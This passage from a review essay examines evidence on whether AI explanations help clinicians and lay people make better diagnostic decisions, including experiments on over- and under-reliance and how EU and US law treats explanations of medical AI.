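| Administration, bed allocation | Nurses | No study | No study | Less detail than for a diagnosis | Rahman and colleagues |
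| Administration | Hospital managers | No study | No study | No study | – |
| Triage, treatment choice, monitoring and administration | Patients | No study | No study | No study | – |

The table's empty cells mostly concern patients, administration and time. None of these studies measured how long users had to read an explanation, so the times the table does list come from imagined alerts or a rough calculation.

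The needs overlap in that users want to know how far they can rely on the output. The Toronto clinicians asked for a certainty score, six of the Australian participants wanted to see the model's certainty or possible bias, and the doctors in the diagnosis study asked about the quality of the prediction. The Spanish respondents ranked clinical validation and algorithmic bias above explainability as factors in trusting a system. A hospital could meet much of this need with test results and well-calibrated probabilities, without explaining how the model works. Brown and colleagues' participants could not choose this kind of information, because all three of their options were explanations of the model.

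### How much weight stated preferences can bear

Small interview studies can establish that a need exists. A few clinicians who want different things are enough to cast doubt on the idea that one explanation suits everyone. But ten interviews cannot show how common a need is, and may miss it altogether. If one clinician in ten would raise a particular concern, a random sample of ten clinicians would miss it about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). The Toronto researchers approached clinicians who already knew about machine-learning tools, so their sample was not random.

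Counts of interview themes are easy to misread. Rahman and colleagues counted how many participants raised each theme, so the eight who did not mention certainty may still have wanted it. Critical care is overrepresented in these studies, and much less is known about what general practitioners or ward pharmacists would ask.

Participants in the Toronto and drug-dose studies responded to hypothetical tools. Rahman, Brown and Sivaraman showed participants output from real models, but these participants were not responsible for the patients. A doctor who asks for a detailed explanation in an hour-long interview might never open it during a night shift.

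People may also prefer explanations that do not help them. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (2025) calls it a "white box paradox" when a persuasive explanation creates undeserved trust in a system. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that convincing explanations of wrong advice reduced the accuracy of lay people but not of experienced physicians. Sivaraman and colleagues relied less on stated preferences because they recorded physicians' reasoning as they made decisions. They could see when information changed a treatment plan, but it is hard to say whether the new plan was better because guidelines do not settle the best treatment for patients this complicated.

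## Controlled experiments with doctors, students and patients

Interviews can reveal what clinicians want from an explanation, but researchers need an experiment to find out whether the explanation improves their decisions. The experiment should compare doctors who see an AI system's advice with an explanation to doctors who see the same advice without one. If the comparison group works without the AI, the experiment measures the combined effect of the advice and the explanation. Suppose doctors are right 70% of the time alone, 76% with the AI's diagnosis, and 77% with the diagnosis and an explanation. The explanation then accounts for only 1 of the 7 percentage points gained over working alone.

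Experiments also need cases in which the AI is wrong, so that they can measure over-reliance (following wrong advice) as well as under-reliance (rejecting correct advice). An explanation that only makes advice more persuasive will reduce under-reliance and increase over-reliance, so it will look useful in any experiment where the AI is always right. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* gave physicians diagnostic advice with or without marks on the X-ray, and they were most accurate with marked advice that carried an AI label. But all the advice was correct, so the experiment could not have detected over-reliance.

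### Lay people judging photographs of moles

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes two large experiments that used both kinds of control. *Nature Medicine* published them in August 2026. In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training each judged whether 12 photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was right on 10 of the 12. Some participants saw only the AI's diagnosis and confidence. Others also saw a Grad-CAM heatmap, similar images with the same diagnosis, or written reasons.

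A separate language model, GPT-4V, wrote the reasons after receiving the classifier's diagnosis. It therefore justified whatever diagnosis it was given, and its text could not faithfully explain how the classifier had decided. When the classifier called a harmless but irregular mole a melanoma, GPT-4V wrote that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". Three dermatologists rated the explanations, and Xu and colleagues report that the text rarely described signs that were absent, but more often relied on signs that were only partly present or hard to see.

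On average, AI advice raised participants' accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%. The table shows the change in percentage points for each kind of advice.

| Advice | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

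The four rows rank in the same order in every column. The explanations that helped most when the AI was right also did the most damage when it was wrong, as we would expect if they made people more willing to accept the advice without helping them judge it. When the AI was right, low-quality written reasons persuaded people more than low-quality heatmaps or similar images did.

Whether written reasons are worth adding therefore depends on how often the AI is right. If *p* is that proportion, and the effects in the table stay constant, written reasons give higher accuracy than the bare diagnosis when

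$$13.4p - 21.1(1-p) > 8.6p - 14.6(1-p)$$

This simplifies to 4.8*p* > 6.5(1 − *p*), or *p* > 0.58. Written reasons do better overall only if the AI is right more than about 58% of the time.

By the same figures, showing only the AI's diagnosis raises average accuracy compared with no AI if the AI is right more than about 63% of the time (14.6/23.2). Adding written reasons lowers this threshold to about 61% (21.1/34.5). If the AI is right 60% of the time, written reasons reduce the harm, but people would still be more accurate without the AI. Above 63%, written reasons raise average accuracy more than the diagnosis alone does.

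This result is less reassuring than it seems, partly because the 58% is a rough figure. After adjusting for differences between participants, Xu and colleagues estimated the extra loss from written reasons at 4.8 points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 9.3). If the extra gain is also 4.8 points, the break-even point could be anywhere from about 6% to 66%. The overall differences between the four kinds of advice were also too small to rule out chance.

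Second, the effects would probably change over time. Someone who noticed that an AI system got four out of ten photographs wrong would probably trust it less, whatever explanations came with its answers.

Third, accuracy counts a missed melanoma and a false alarm as equal errors, though the first can be fatal and the second usually leads to an unnecessary appointment. Most of the improvement was on harmless moles, where accuracy rose by about 11 points. Since half the photographs showed melanomas and the average gain was 6 points, accuracy on melanomas rose by only about 1 point. A developer who cared most about missed cancers would have to redo the break-even calculation for melanomas alone.

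### Primary care physicians and medical students

In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians saw 12 photographs of skin diseases and typed up to three possible diagnoses for each. Ten of the photographs showed one of four conditions, including Lyme disease and a skin lymphoma, and the other two showed conditions from a list of 30 more. The AI was correct about 79% of the time. Without the AI's advice, the physicians put the correct diagnosis first in only 11.5% of cases, and the advice raised this by 21.5 percentage points.

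These physicians benefited most from the diagnosis alone (+25.8 points) and least from written reasons (+17.7), the reverse of the result for lay people, but the 8.1-point difference was not statistically significant. Wrong advice had almost no effect on the physicians' accuracy, whichever kind of explanation came with it. Xu and colleagues conclude that clinical expertise protected them.

The physicians' low starting accuracy makes this conclusion hard to assess. Lay people began at about 70%, so wrong advice could lower their accuracy by up to 70 points, whereas the physicians' accuracy could fall by at most 11.5 points. For example, if a patient has Lyme disease and a physician switches from ringworm to the AI's wrong answer of eczema, the physician has followed wrong advice but their accuracy on that case stays at zero.

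Xu and colleagues also counted "deferential" participants, those who were wrong on every case where the AI was wrong. This measure has a similar problem, because among physicians it can hardly distinguish deferring to the AI from not knowing the answer. Each physician saw two or three such cases on average. A physician with an 11.5% chance of being right on each would get them all wrong about 70% to 78% of the time, even without looking at the AI's advice. A lay person with a 70% chance of being right on each of two photographs would get both wrong 9% of the time.

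It also makes the comparison with medical students harder to interpret. Xu and colleagues gave the same task to 320 students to check whether its difficulty explained the physicians' resilience. More students than physicians were deferential, and the students' accuracy depended more on whether the AI was right. That supports the view that experience protects people, but students who knew less dermatology would count as deferential more often for that reason alone.

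The physicians' results also suggest that they were reluctant to take any advice. With an AI system that was right in about 79% of cases, they put the correct diagnosis first in only about 33%. Someone who rejects much of the advice will avoid many of the AI's errors but also miss many of its correct answers.

One clear benefit of written reasons was that they brought physicians' confidence closer to their accuracy. The correlation between the two was 0.49 with written reasons and 0.08 without AI. This matters because a physician who knows they are unsure can refer the patient to a dermatologist.

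### Seeing the AI's answer first

In half of their comparison, Xu and colleagues varied when participants saw the AI's advice. Some participants made their own diagnosis before seeing the advice. Others saw the advice first, made a diagnosis, and then reconsidered it with the advice hidden. By the end, both groups had looked at each photograph twice and received the same information.

Their final accuracy differed by only 0.5 points among lay people and 2 points among physicians, and neither difference was significant. But seeing the advice first led to worse results when the AI was wrong, and it raised the share of deferential participants. Among lay people the average increase was 8.4 points, which could have been due to chance. Among physicians the largest increase, 19 points, came with written reasons. Columbia DBMI quotes Xu as calling this a form of automation bias that was visible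 even in physicians.

These results favour asking for the doctor's own diagnosis first, as Xu and colleagues recommend. However, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, cite earlier research on diagnostic software in which early suggestions improved doctors' accuracy, while suggestions made after they had formed a hypothesis did little. Both effects may be real, since a doctor who already has a diagnosis in mind is harder to mislead but also harder to correct. The better order would then depend on how often the AI is right.

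### Radiologists and step-by-step reasons

Spitzer and colleagues tested written AI explanations on 101 American radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 cases from a teaching series in the *New England Journal of Medicine* (2,020 diagnoses in total). Each case had a short description and at least one CT or MRI image, and the radiologists typed their answers. One group had no AI. The others received advice from GPT-4 in one of three forms: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of the five likeliest diagnoses with a short comment on each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasons.

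The radiologists with step-by-step reasons were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 points higher than the group without AI (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2) and 7.2 points higher than the group with a single diagnosis (0.3 to 14.2). The group with the list of five scored only 2.5 points higher than the group without AI, a difference that could have been due to chance.

But the groups received different advice, because asking GPT-4 for step-by-step reasons also changed its diagnoses. It was right in 80% of cases when it gave step-by-step reasons, compared with 75% for the single diagnosis and 65% for the first entry on the list. One more correct answer in 20 cases could by itself raise the radiologists' accuracy by as much as 5 points, which is most of the 7.2 points.

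Spitzer and colleagues checked for this in two ways. When they adjusted statistically for whether the advice and its explanation were correct, step-by-step reasons still came first. When they kept only the cases in which all three forms were right or all three were wrong, step-by-step reasons had no significant effect. Accuracy in those cases was 94.0% with step-by-step reasons, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with the single diagnosis. They argue that this second check removes the cases where AI support matters most. That objection is fair, but the quality of the advice also differed in the removed cases, so it remains unclear how much the reasons themselves contributed.

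Spitzer and colleagues' figures give little support to their belief that step-by-step reasons helped radiologists catch GPT-4's errors. When the diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, radiologists gave the same answer as the AI 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasons and 30.6% with a single diagnosis. Step-by-step reasons had a clear advantage only over a list of diagnoses, where the figure was 80%. In three of the 20 cases, the correct diagnosis was further down that list, so radiologists could have found it there.

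It is unclear why the list misled people. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a doctor who sees five named options is less likely to think of a sixth. The list was also wrong in more cases, and in different ones, where an unaided radiologist may have made the same mistake. Each format had only four to seven wrong diagnoses, so one or two unusual cases could produce a large difference.

The radiologists rated the three formats about equally helpful. If Spitzer and colleagues had asked only for opinions, as most interview studies do, they would have seen no reason to prefer one format. GPT-4 alone was also more accurate than every group of radiologists, so even those given the most useful format did not follow some of its correct advice.

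### When an explanation reveals an error

An explanation can help people reject wrong advice only if it looks worse when the advice is wrong. Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) designed an experiment around this condition in *Fool Me Once?*. Their 85 participants were doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not radiologists. Each judged 80 X-rays with AI findings, in four randomly ordered sets of 20. One set had no explanations, one had heatmaps, one had written explanations and one had both. Participants believed they were using four AI systems, but one classifier produced all the findings, and it was right 70% of the time. Using a single classifier avoids the problem of unequal advice in Spitzer and colleagues' comparison.

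Written explanations on their own led to significant over-reliance. Adding a heatmap reduced it, possibly because readers could check the text against the heatmap, and the combination was the most useful of the four versions. If the text describes fluid at the base of the right lung and the heatmap is brightest at the left shoulder, the reader has a reason for doubt that neither would have given alone.

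Three radiologists had rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how much of its clinical content was correct. This is a different property from faithfulness, and also from the correctness of the diagnosis, since a text can describe a shadow accurately and name the wrong cause. The ratings made it possible to separate four situations:

| | Explanation mostly correct | Explanation with many errors |
|---|---|---|
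| **AI right** | Convinces: participants rightly accepted pneumonia | Confuses: accuracy on a case of aspiration fell below that with the bare finding |
| **AI wrong** | Misleads: participants accepted a wrong finding of bleeding in the lung | Reveals: participants noticed that a finding of collapsed lung tissue was wrong |

A good explanation of a wrong finding is thus harmful, while a bad one is useful because it warns the doctor. Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary system, which highlighted punctuation marks whenever it was wrong, would have helped its users for the same reason. Making explanations more accurate in every case would remove this warning. A doctor deciding whether to trust an alert needs an explanation whose quality falls when the prediction is wrong. Developers can check for this before they recruit doctors by asking specialists to rate explanations for cases with known diagnoses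 and comparing the ratings for right and wrong predictions.

Language models may be poor at giving such warnings because they can produce convincing arguments for a wrong answer. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports on a study from Seoul National University Hospital, published in August 2026, in which 10 readers diagnosed 100 chest-imaging cases. In one set-up, GPT-5 used radiologists' written descriptions and was right 76% of the time, while in the other, GPT-4o used the images and was right 27% of the time.

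Better-written reasons made readers less likely to reject correct suggestions (odds ratio 0.79) and more likely to accept wrong ones (odds ratio 1.71). An odds ratio compares the odds of an event in two situations, and 1 means no difference. In one case, the model mistook a benign-looking growth on the lining of the lung for a sarcoma and gave reasons that scored 4 out of 5 for quality. Four of the five readers accepted the wrong answer. In another, three of the five readers missed a dangerous fungal infection at first, but all five chose the correct diagnosis after reading the model's reasons.

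Readers with more expertise were less likely to accept wrong suggestions (odds ratio 0.54). RT Medical's *Expertise is what separates help from trap* concludes from this that doctors should record their own diagnosis before consulting a model. That may be good advice, but the Seoul study could not test it because every reader worked unaided first. The study also never showed readers a diagnosis without reasons, so it can compare better reasons with worse ones but cannot show the effect of giving reasons at all.

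### Two melanoma studies with different results

In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2023) built a classifier that explains its diagnoses in terms dermatologists use. It looks for features such as black dots at the edge of the lesion, and diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two that indicate the disease. Unlike a heatmap, its explanation names the features it found as well as outlining where they are.

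The 116 clinicians in the study first diagnosed images without help, then with the classifier's diagnosis, and finally with its explanations too. Their average accuracy was 66.2%, 72.3% and 73.2%, respectively. The classifier's diagnosis therefore accounted for nearly all of the improvement, and the extra 0.9 points from the explanations could easily have been chance.

The explanations had a much larger effect on clinicians' confidence and trust. Compared with seeing the system's diagnosis alone, confidence in their own diagnoses rose by 12% and trust in the system by 18%. Clinicians also agreed with the system slightly more often. When it was wrong, their agreement rose from 63% to 67.9%, though this increase was not significant. The explanations would have seemed successful in a study that measured only trust, as many of those reviewed by Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues did.

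In the final phase, clinicians also saw how certain the classifier was. The clinicians whom Tonekaboni and colleagues interviewed had asked for this information. Yet clinicians in the experiment trusted the system the same amount, about 7 out of 10, whether its certainty was high or low. They were slightly less confident in their own diagnoses when the system was uncertain, so they had not ignored the information entirely.

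Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, tried again with an improved classifier that showed only its highest-confidence explanation. This time accuracy rose significantly, from 79.9% with the diagnosis alone to 82.7% with explanations. Showing less may have helped, because the earlier system had also listed low-confidence features.

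The study's design may also explain the gain. Each of the 76 dermatologists saw one set of 16 images twice, always with the explanations the second time. Chanda and colleagues cite evidence that dermatologists remember such images poorly, but familiarity with the task or more care the second time could also have raised scores, and no group saw the diagnosis without explanations both times. The gain of 2.8 points was small enough for such effects to matter. One image is worth about 6 points of a dermatologist's score, so the gain was less than half an image per person.

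The average also hides differences between people. Thirty-four dermatologists did better with explanations, 20 did worse and 22 stayed the same, though much of this spread is probably due to chance because there were so few images. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, by Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, examines the same kind of variation among clinicians estimating the age of a pregnancy from images. Experience does not clearly explain these differences. In the first melanoma study, clinicians with more experience of examining lesions under magnification gained more from explanations, and those who rarely did so got worse, but the second study found no such relationship.

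### Rejecting correct advice

Under-reliance on AI can do more damage than over-reliance, though it gets less attention. In *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024) asked 125 radiologists, other physicians and medical trainees to look for bleeding in 50 CT scans of the head. Each participant read every scan without AI, with only a prediction, and with a prediction and marks on the scan, in separate sessions and in random order. The random order is a clear improvement on the melanoma studies because practice cannot systematically favour one version.

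Readers lost more accuracy by rejecting correct predictions than by accepting wrong ones, and they tended to reject correct predictions when they were uncertain. The marks reduced this under-reliance and improved performance, especially on difficult scans with bleeding.

*Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) reports, citing the version published in *The Lancet Digital Health*, that the AI was right in 80% of cases. That figure helps explain why under-reliance caused more errors than over-reliance. In 100 scans, 80 predictions are correct and 20 are wrong. A reader who rejects 10% of the correct predictions makes 8 errors, as many as a reader who accepts 40% of the wrong ones. If the AI were right only half the time, equal rates of the two mistakes would produce equal numbers of errors.

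Yesil reports an odds ratio of 1.84 for a correct diagnosis with correct, marked AI predictions compared with no AI. This ratio combines the effect of the predictions with that of the marks, so it does not measure the effect of the marks alone.

Marks on a brain scan may also be easier to use than a heatmap of a mole, because a reader can look at the marked spot and decide whether there is a bleed. A Grad-CAM heatmap shows which parts of the image influenced the network's output, but this does not tell a lay person whether the mole is dangerous. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, heatmaps improved accuracy by only 0.7 points over a diagnosis alone. Location alone is not always enough for doctors either. Kayser and colleagues cite a study of lung nodules by Tang and colleagues in which location maps did not improve performance.

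### Time and attention

Explanations take time to read, although developers often present AI as a way to save doctors' time. Yesil reports that Gaube and colleagues' readers were on average 1.8 seconds faster per scan with correct, marked predictions than without AI, a difference within the range of chance. In the second melanoma study, Chanda and colleagues tracked dermatologists' eyes and counted how often they paused on a point. When dermatologists agreed with the AI, the average rose from 14.2 pauses with only the diagnosis to 16.7 with an explanation. When they disagreed, it rose from 19.6 to 22.7. The extra pauses do not necessarily mean harder thinking, because the explanation also gave dermatologists more to look at.

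Written reasons take even longer to read. In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, they averaged 189 words, compared with 63 for the single diagnosis. At 240 words a minute, the longer text adds about half a minute per case. That is acceptable for a puzzling tumour, but a radiologist with 50 scans to report would spend an extra 26 minutes reading.

### Comparing the experiments

The table compares the experiments. The last column gives the effect of adding an explanation to the AI's advice, where the researchers measured it.

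| Study | Task | Users | Explanation | Order of presentation | AI accuracy | Effect over bare advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, lay people | Melanoma or harmless mole | 623 lay people | Written reasons | Own answer first, or AI first | 83% | +2.9 points (+4.8 when AI right, −6.5 when wrong) |
| Xu and colleagues, physicians | Naming a skin disease | 153 primary care physicians | Written reasons | Own answer first, or AI first | 79% | −8.1 points, not significant |
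| Spitzer and colleagues | Radiology teaching cases | 101 radiologists | Step-by-step reasons | Advice with the case | 80% (bare advice 75%) | +7.2 points |
| Kayser and colleagues | Chest X-rays | 85 non-specialist doctors and students | Text, heatmap or both | Versions in random order | 70% | More over-reliance with text alone; both together most useful |
| Chanda and colleagues, first study | Melanoma or harmless mole | 116 clinicians | Named features, outlined | No AI, bare advice, then explanation | 81% on test images | +0.9 points, not significant |
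| Chanda and colleagues, second study | Melanoma or harmless mole | 76 dermatologists | Surest feature, outlined | Bare advice, then explanation | 87% on test images | +2.8 points |
| Gaube and colleagues | Bleeding on head CT | 125 radiologists, physicians and trainees | Marks on the scan | Versions in random order | 80% | Less under-reliance |
| Seoul study, reported by AuntMinnie | Chest imaging | 10 readers | Written reasons | Own answer first | 76% or 27% | No bare advice to compare |

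Expertise could explain why written reasons caused over-reliance in some experiments and not in others. Over-reliance appeared among lay people and among doctors and students who were not radiologists, but the radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' study accepted wrong diagnoses no more often with step-by-step reasons than without. The Seoul study is consistent with this explanation, since its more expert readers were harder to mislead. Specialists can compare the reasons with knowledge that beginners may largely lack.

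Differences in the AI's accuracy could explain why Gaube and colleagues worry about under-reliance while others warn against over-reliance. Accuracy could also affect fairness. Xu and colleagues found that AI advice nearly halved the gap in lay people's accuracy between light and dark skin. They cite an experiment by Groh and colleagues in which a similarly accurate system also narrowed the gap among physicians, but a system that was right only 47% of the time widened it.

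Written reasons appeared to be the best format for radiologists and the worst for primary care physicians. The tasks, the quality of the advice and the doctors' starting accuracy all differed, and any of these could explain the contrast. The two results may also be compatible, because a benefit of 2 or 3 points lies within both confidence intervals. The interval for primary care physicians runs from a loss of 20.7 points to a gain of 4.4, and the interval for radiologists runs from a gain of 0.3 points to a gain of 14.2.

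The two melanoma studies conflict on whether experienced clinicians gain more from explanations, although the same research group ran both with similar systems. The evidence is also mixed on whether the AI's advice should come before or after the doctor's own diagnosis. A single experiment that varied both the order and the AI's accuracy could settle which order is better.

The language models in these experiments were also older than those in use by December 2026. Xu and colleagues and Spitzer and colleagues both used versions of GPT-4, and the newest model in any of the studies was GPT-5. More accurate models would give wrong advice less often. If the AI were right 95% of the time and the effects on lay people stayed the same, written reasons would beat the bare diagnosis by about 4 points instead of 3. But newer models also write more persuasively, and in the Seoul study persuasive reasons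 made the AI's errors harder to catch. People may also stop checking for errors if they rarely see them.

### Evidence from working hospitals

In all of these experiments, participants judged past cases on a screen, usually without the patient's full history, and their answers did not affect any patient's care. Because they were taking part in a study, they also knew or could reasonably suspect that the AI would sometimes be wrong. In practice, a radiologist on a night shift is interrupted, has a queue of scans to read and is legally responsible for the result.

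Studies suggest that even the benefit of AI itself can disappear in hospitals. EMJ's *Does AI Improve Diagnostic Accuracy of Intracranial Haemorrhage?* describes a prospective study of 9,954 head CT scans from 2021 at one medical centre. AI assistance did not significantly improve how accurately radiologists found bleeding or how quickly they reported it. In a clinical trial described in Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026), certified diagnostic software saved doctors time but did not make their diagnoses more accurate.

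Neither study compared advice with and without an explanation, so neither shows whether explanations would have helped. Finding out would take a large trial. If explanations raise accuracy from 79.9% to 82.7%, as in the second melanoma study, a trial would need about 3,000 diagnoses with explanations and 3,000 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would need more if the same doctors made many of the diagnoses, since one doctor's decisions tend to resemble each other. Measuring over-reliance also requires enough cases in which the AI is wrong, and an AI that is right 95% of the time would be wrong in only about 300 of the 6,000 diagnoses.

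## Laws, and the argument over requiring explanations

Legislators wrote rules about explanation without waiting for a trial of that size. The European rules come mainly from the EU's AI Act of 2024 and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Neither law requires a particular kind of explanation, such as a heatmap. Most of the AI Act's duties for medical software have not yet taken effect.

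### What manufacturers must give hospitals

The AI Act places its main duties on "high-risk" systems, which fall into two groups. Annex I covers products already subject to EU safety law, including medical devices. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as deciding who qualifies for public benefits. Taylor Wessing, a law firm, explains that most AI medical devices belong to the first group because an outside body must assess them before sale. A few low-risk devices that manufacturers certify themselves may not.

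Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for a hospital to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The manufacturer must supply instructions that state the system's purpose, tested accuracy and known risks. The instructions must describe the system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable", so software with no explanation feature could arguably comply.

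Test results are enough for a hospital to interpret a score of 87% if "interpret" means knowing that 87 of every 100 nodules with that score turn out to be cancer, but not if it means knowing why one particular nodule received that score.

Article 14 requires that the staff who oversee a system can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and remain aware of the danger of over-reliance. These aims can conflict. For example, a manufacturer might add written reasons to help staff interpret a diagnosis, but in some experiments such reasons made people more likely to accept wrong advice. Article 14 does not specifically require the manufacturer to check for this.

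Both articles were due to apply to medical devices from August 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed that date to 2 August 2028 and set 2 December 2027 as the date for Annex III systems. Technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time.

Models already on sale by those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption applies to new copies of an old model, so a private hospital could buy a scan-reading model in 2029 that neither article covers, if the manufacturer first sold it before August 2028 and has not significantly changed its design.

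The EU may also narrow these duties before they take effect. By August 2027, the European Commission must specify which duties it will limit because medical device law already gives equal protection. In December 2025, the Commission separately proposed moving medical devices into a part of Annex I where the AI Act applies only to a limited extent, according to Osborne Clarke, another law firm. As the Act stands, Articles 13 and 14 do not apply to products in that part.

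### A patient asks about a biopsy

*The Right to Understand in Health Care AI* (Ankolekar, 2026) describes a radiologist whose AI system flags a nodule on a lung scan and gives an 87% probability of cancer, with a heatmap. The patient asks why the computer thinks it is cancer. Suppose the radiologist agrees that the nodule looks suspicious, and the patient has a biopsy and afterwards wants a proper answer.

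Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The hospital would have to provide these explanations. But the right covers only systems listed in Annex III, and a scan reader is high-risk because it is a medical device under Annex I, so the patient does not appear to have this right. Ankolekar reads the Act more broadly, as giving patients a legal basis to seek explanations of AI-driven medical recommendations, but the wording of the article does not support that. The duty to tell people that a high-risk system helped make a decision about them, which activeMind.legal reproduces, is also limited to Annex III systems.

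The European Commission's examples of Annex III systems include software that ranks emergency patients without making a clinical assessment or diagnosis, and software that decides who is eligible for a mammogram invitation. A patient could therefore demand an explanation for a place in a queue, but not for a biopsy. The Commission's guidance on which systems are high-risk was still a draft in August 2026, according to Kowalski (2026), a lawyer at DAC Beachcroft.

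Even these patients probably cannot use the right yet. Article 86 is outside the chapter that the Omnibus postponed, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027, and the exemption for older models seems to cover every system now in use.

The GDPR is already in force, but it has a different gap. Article 22 restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, and Article 15 entitles people subject to such decisions to meaningful information about the logic involved. Here a radiologist made the decision, so these provisions may not apply. Ankolekar points out that human oversight, which is meant to protect patients, can weaken their claim to an explanation.

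The Court of Justice of the EU narrowed this gap in 2023, when it ruled that a credit score counts as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The same reasoning might cover a radiologist who approves whatever the software suggests, but probably not one who examines the nodule. Either way, the patient can use the GDPR's general right of access to request their personal data, which should include the stored score.

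In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if the doctor can independently review the basis of its recommendations and does not have to rely mainly on them. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends that such software include a plain-language description of its method, data and validation, and flag missing patient information. In guidance revised in January 2026, the FDA also said that it would generally not enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

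Software that fails this test can still be sold, but its manufacturer must meet the requirements for a medical device, which usually include evidence of safety and performance. American law thus partly treats explanation and validation as alternatives. The test is irrelevant to the biopsy patient, because software that analyses medical images cannot qualify for the exemption. The test also gives patients no right to an explanation.

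| Rule | Who provides what | To whom | Position for the scan reader in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Manufacturer: instructions, tested accuracy, means of oversight | Hospital | Starts 2 August 2028; older models mostly exempt |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Hospital: the AI's role and the main elements of the decision | Patient | Does not appear to apply |
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Hospital: meaningful information about the logic | Patient | In force, but probably not if a radiologist made the decision |
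| US independent-review test | Manufacturer: the basis of each recommendation | Doctor | In force, but image software cannot use the exemption |

### What counts as meaningful

The best guidance on "meaningful" comes from the 2025 judgment *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. An Austrian customer was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check, and asked how the check had worked. According to *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from BEUC, a federation of European consumer groups, the company had to explain concisely and intelligibly the procedure and principles that had produced the customer's actual result. BEUC argues that the same standard should govern Article 86.

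The court also held that handing over a complex formula is not enough. It suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how different personal data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. This helps a credit applicant check whether the company recorded the right income, but it is less useful to the biopsy patient, who has nothing to correct after learning that the score would have been 20% if the nodule had been smaller and smoother.

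Ankolekar proposes that an explanation for patients should cover what the system recommends, which decision the recommendation is for, how confident the system is in practical terms, its main limitations, and the alternatives. The biopsy patient might be told that the software rated the nodule as probably cancer, that about 13 of every 100 people with this score do not have cancer, that the software is less reliable in people with scarred lungs, and that a repeat scan in three months was the alternative. All of this except the score comes from validation and ordinary medical knowledge. Ankolekar would judge such explanations by whether patients can answer questions about them afterwards, which is a better test than whether the hospital handed over a document.

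### Whether validation should come first

Scholars disagree on whether the law should demand more. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) reviewed 34 publications that argue for or against requiring explanations, and found neither a consensus nor a trend over time. One camp follows the philosopher Alex John London, who puts accuracy above explanation, and the other follows Luciano Floridi, who would add explicability to the four traditional principles of medical ethics.

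In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argue that current methods can help developers study a model's general behaviour but cannot justify a decision about one patient. With a heatmap, the radiologist has to guess what the network found in the nodule, and will naturally guess something that makes medical sense. Ghassemi and colleagues want hospitals to rely on rigorous validation instead.

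Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, reply that this problem mainly affects images. In a health record each input has a clear meaning, so a clinician who sees that BMI and glucose drove a prediction may be able to judge whether it is sensible. But attributions for BMI were misleading in Martin and Haufe's simulation, so a clinician who knows exactly what BMI is could still misread its attribution.

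Cinà and colleagues also note that doctors already weigh conflicting evidence, such as a scan that suggests an infection and a blood test that does not. An explanation would be one more item to consider. Researchers can measure how often a blood test is wrong, but without a reference answer they can't do the same for a SHAP chart, so the doctor has no basis for deciding how much weight to give the chart.

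Cinà and colleagues are more convincing on the limits of validation. Trials are slow and expensive, and their participants often differ from ordinary patients. Developers could use explanations to discard a bad model before a trial begins. For example, a randomised trial of the pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low-risk might have exposed the fault only after some of those patients had gone without intensive care.

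A developer who screens out every model that looks implausible will also discard some good ones, including accurate models that rely on suppressor variables.

Validation can also hide failures in small groups. Suppose a tool is right for only 60% of patients in a group that makes up 5% of the total, and for 97% of everyone else. Its overall accuracy is still about 95%. Unlike an explanation of one patient's score, separate results for each group would reveal the problem. Yet Article 13 requires manufacturers to report performance for particular groups only "when appropriate".

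Validation is still necessary, and Cinà and colleagues say that explanation cannot replace it. They disagree with Ghassemi and colleagues mainly about whether doctors should also see explanations for individual patients. The experiments support caution here, since explanations sometimes helped doctors and sometimes misled them.

### The comparison with drugs

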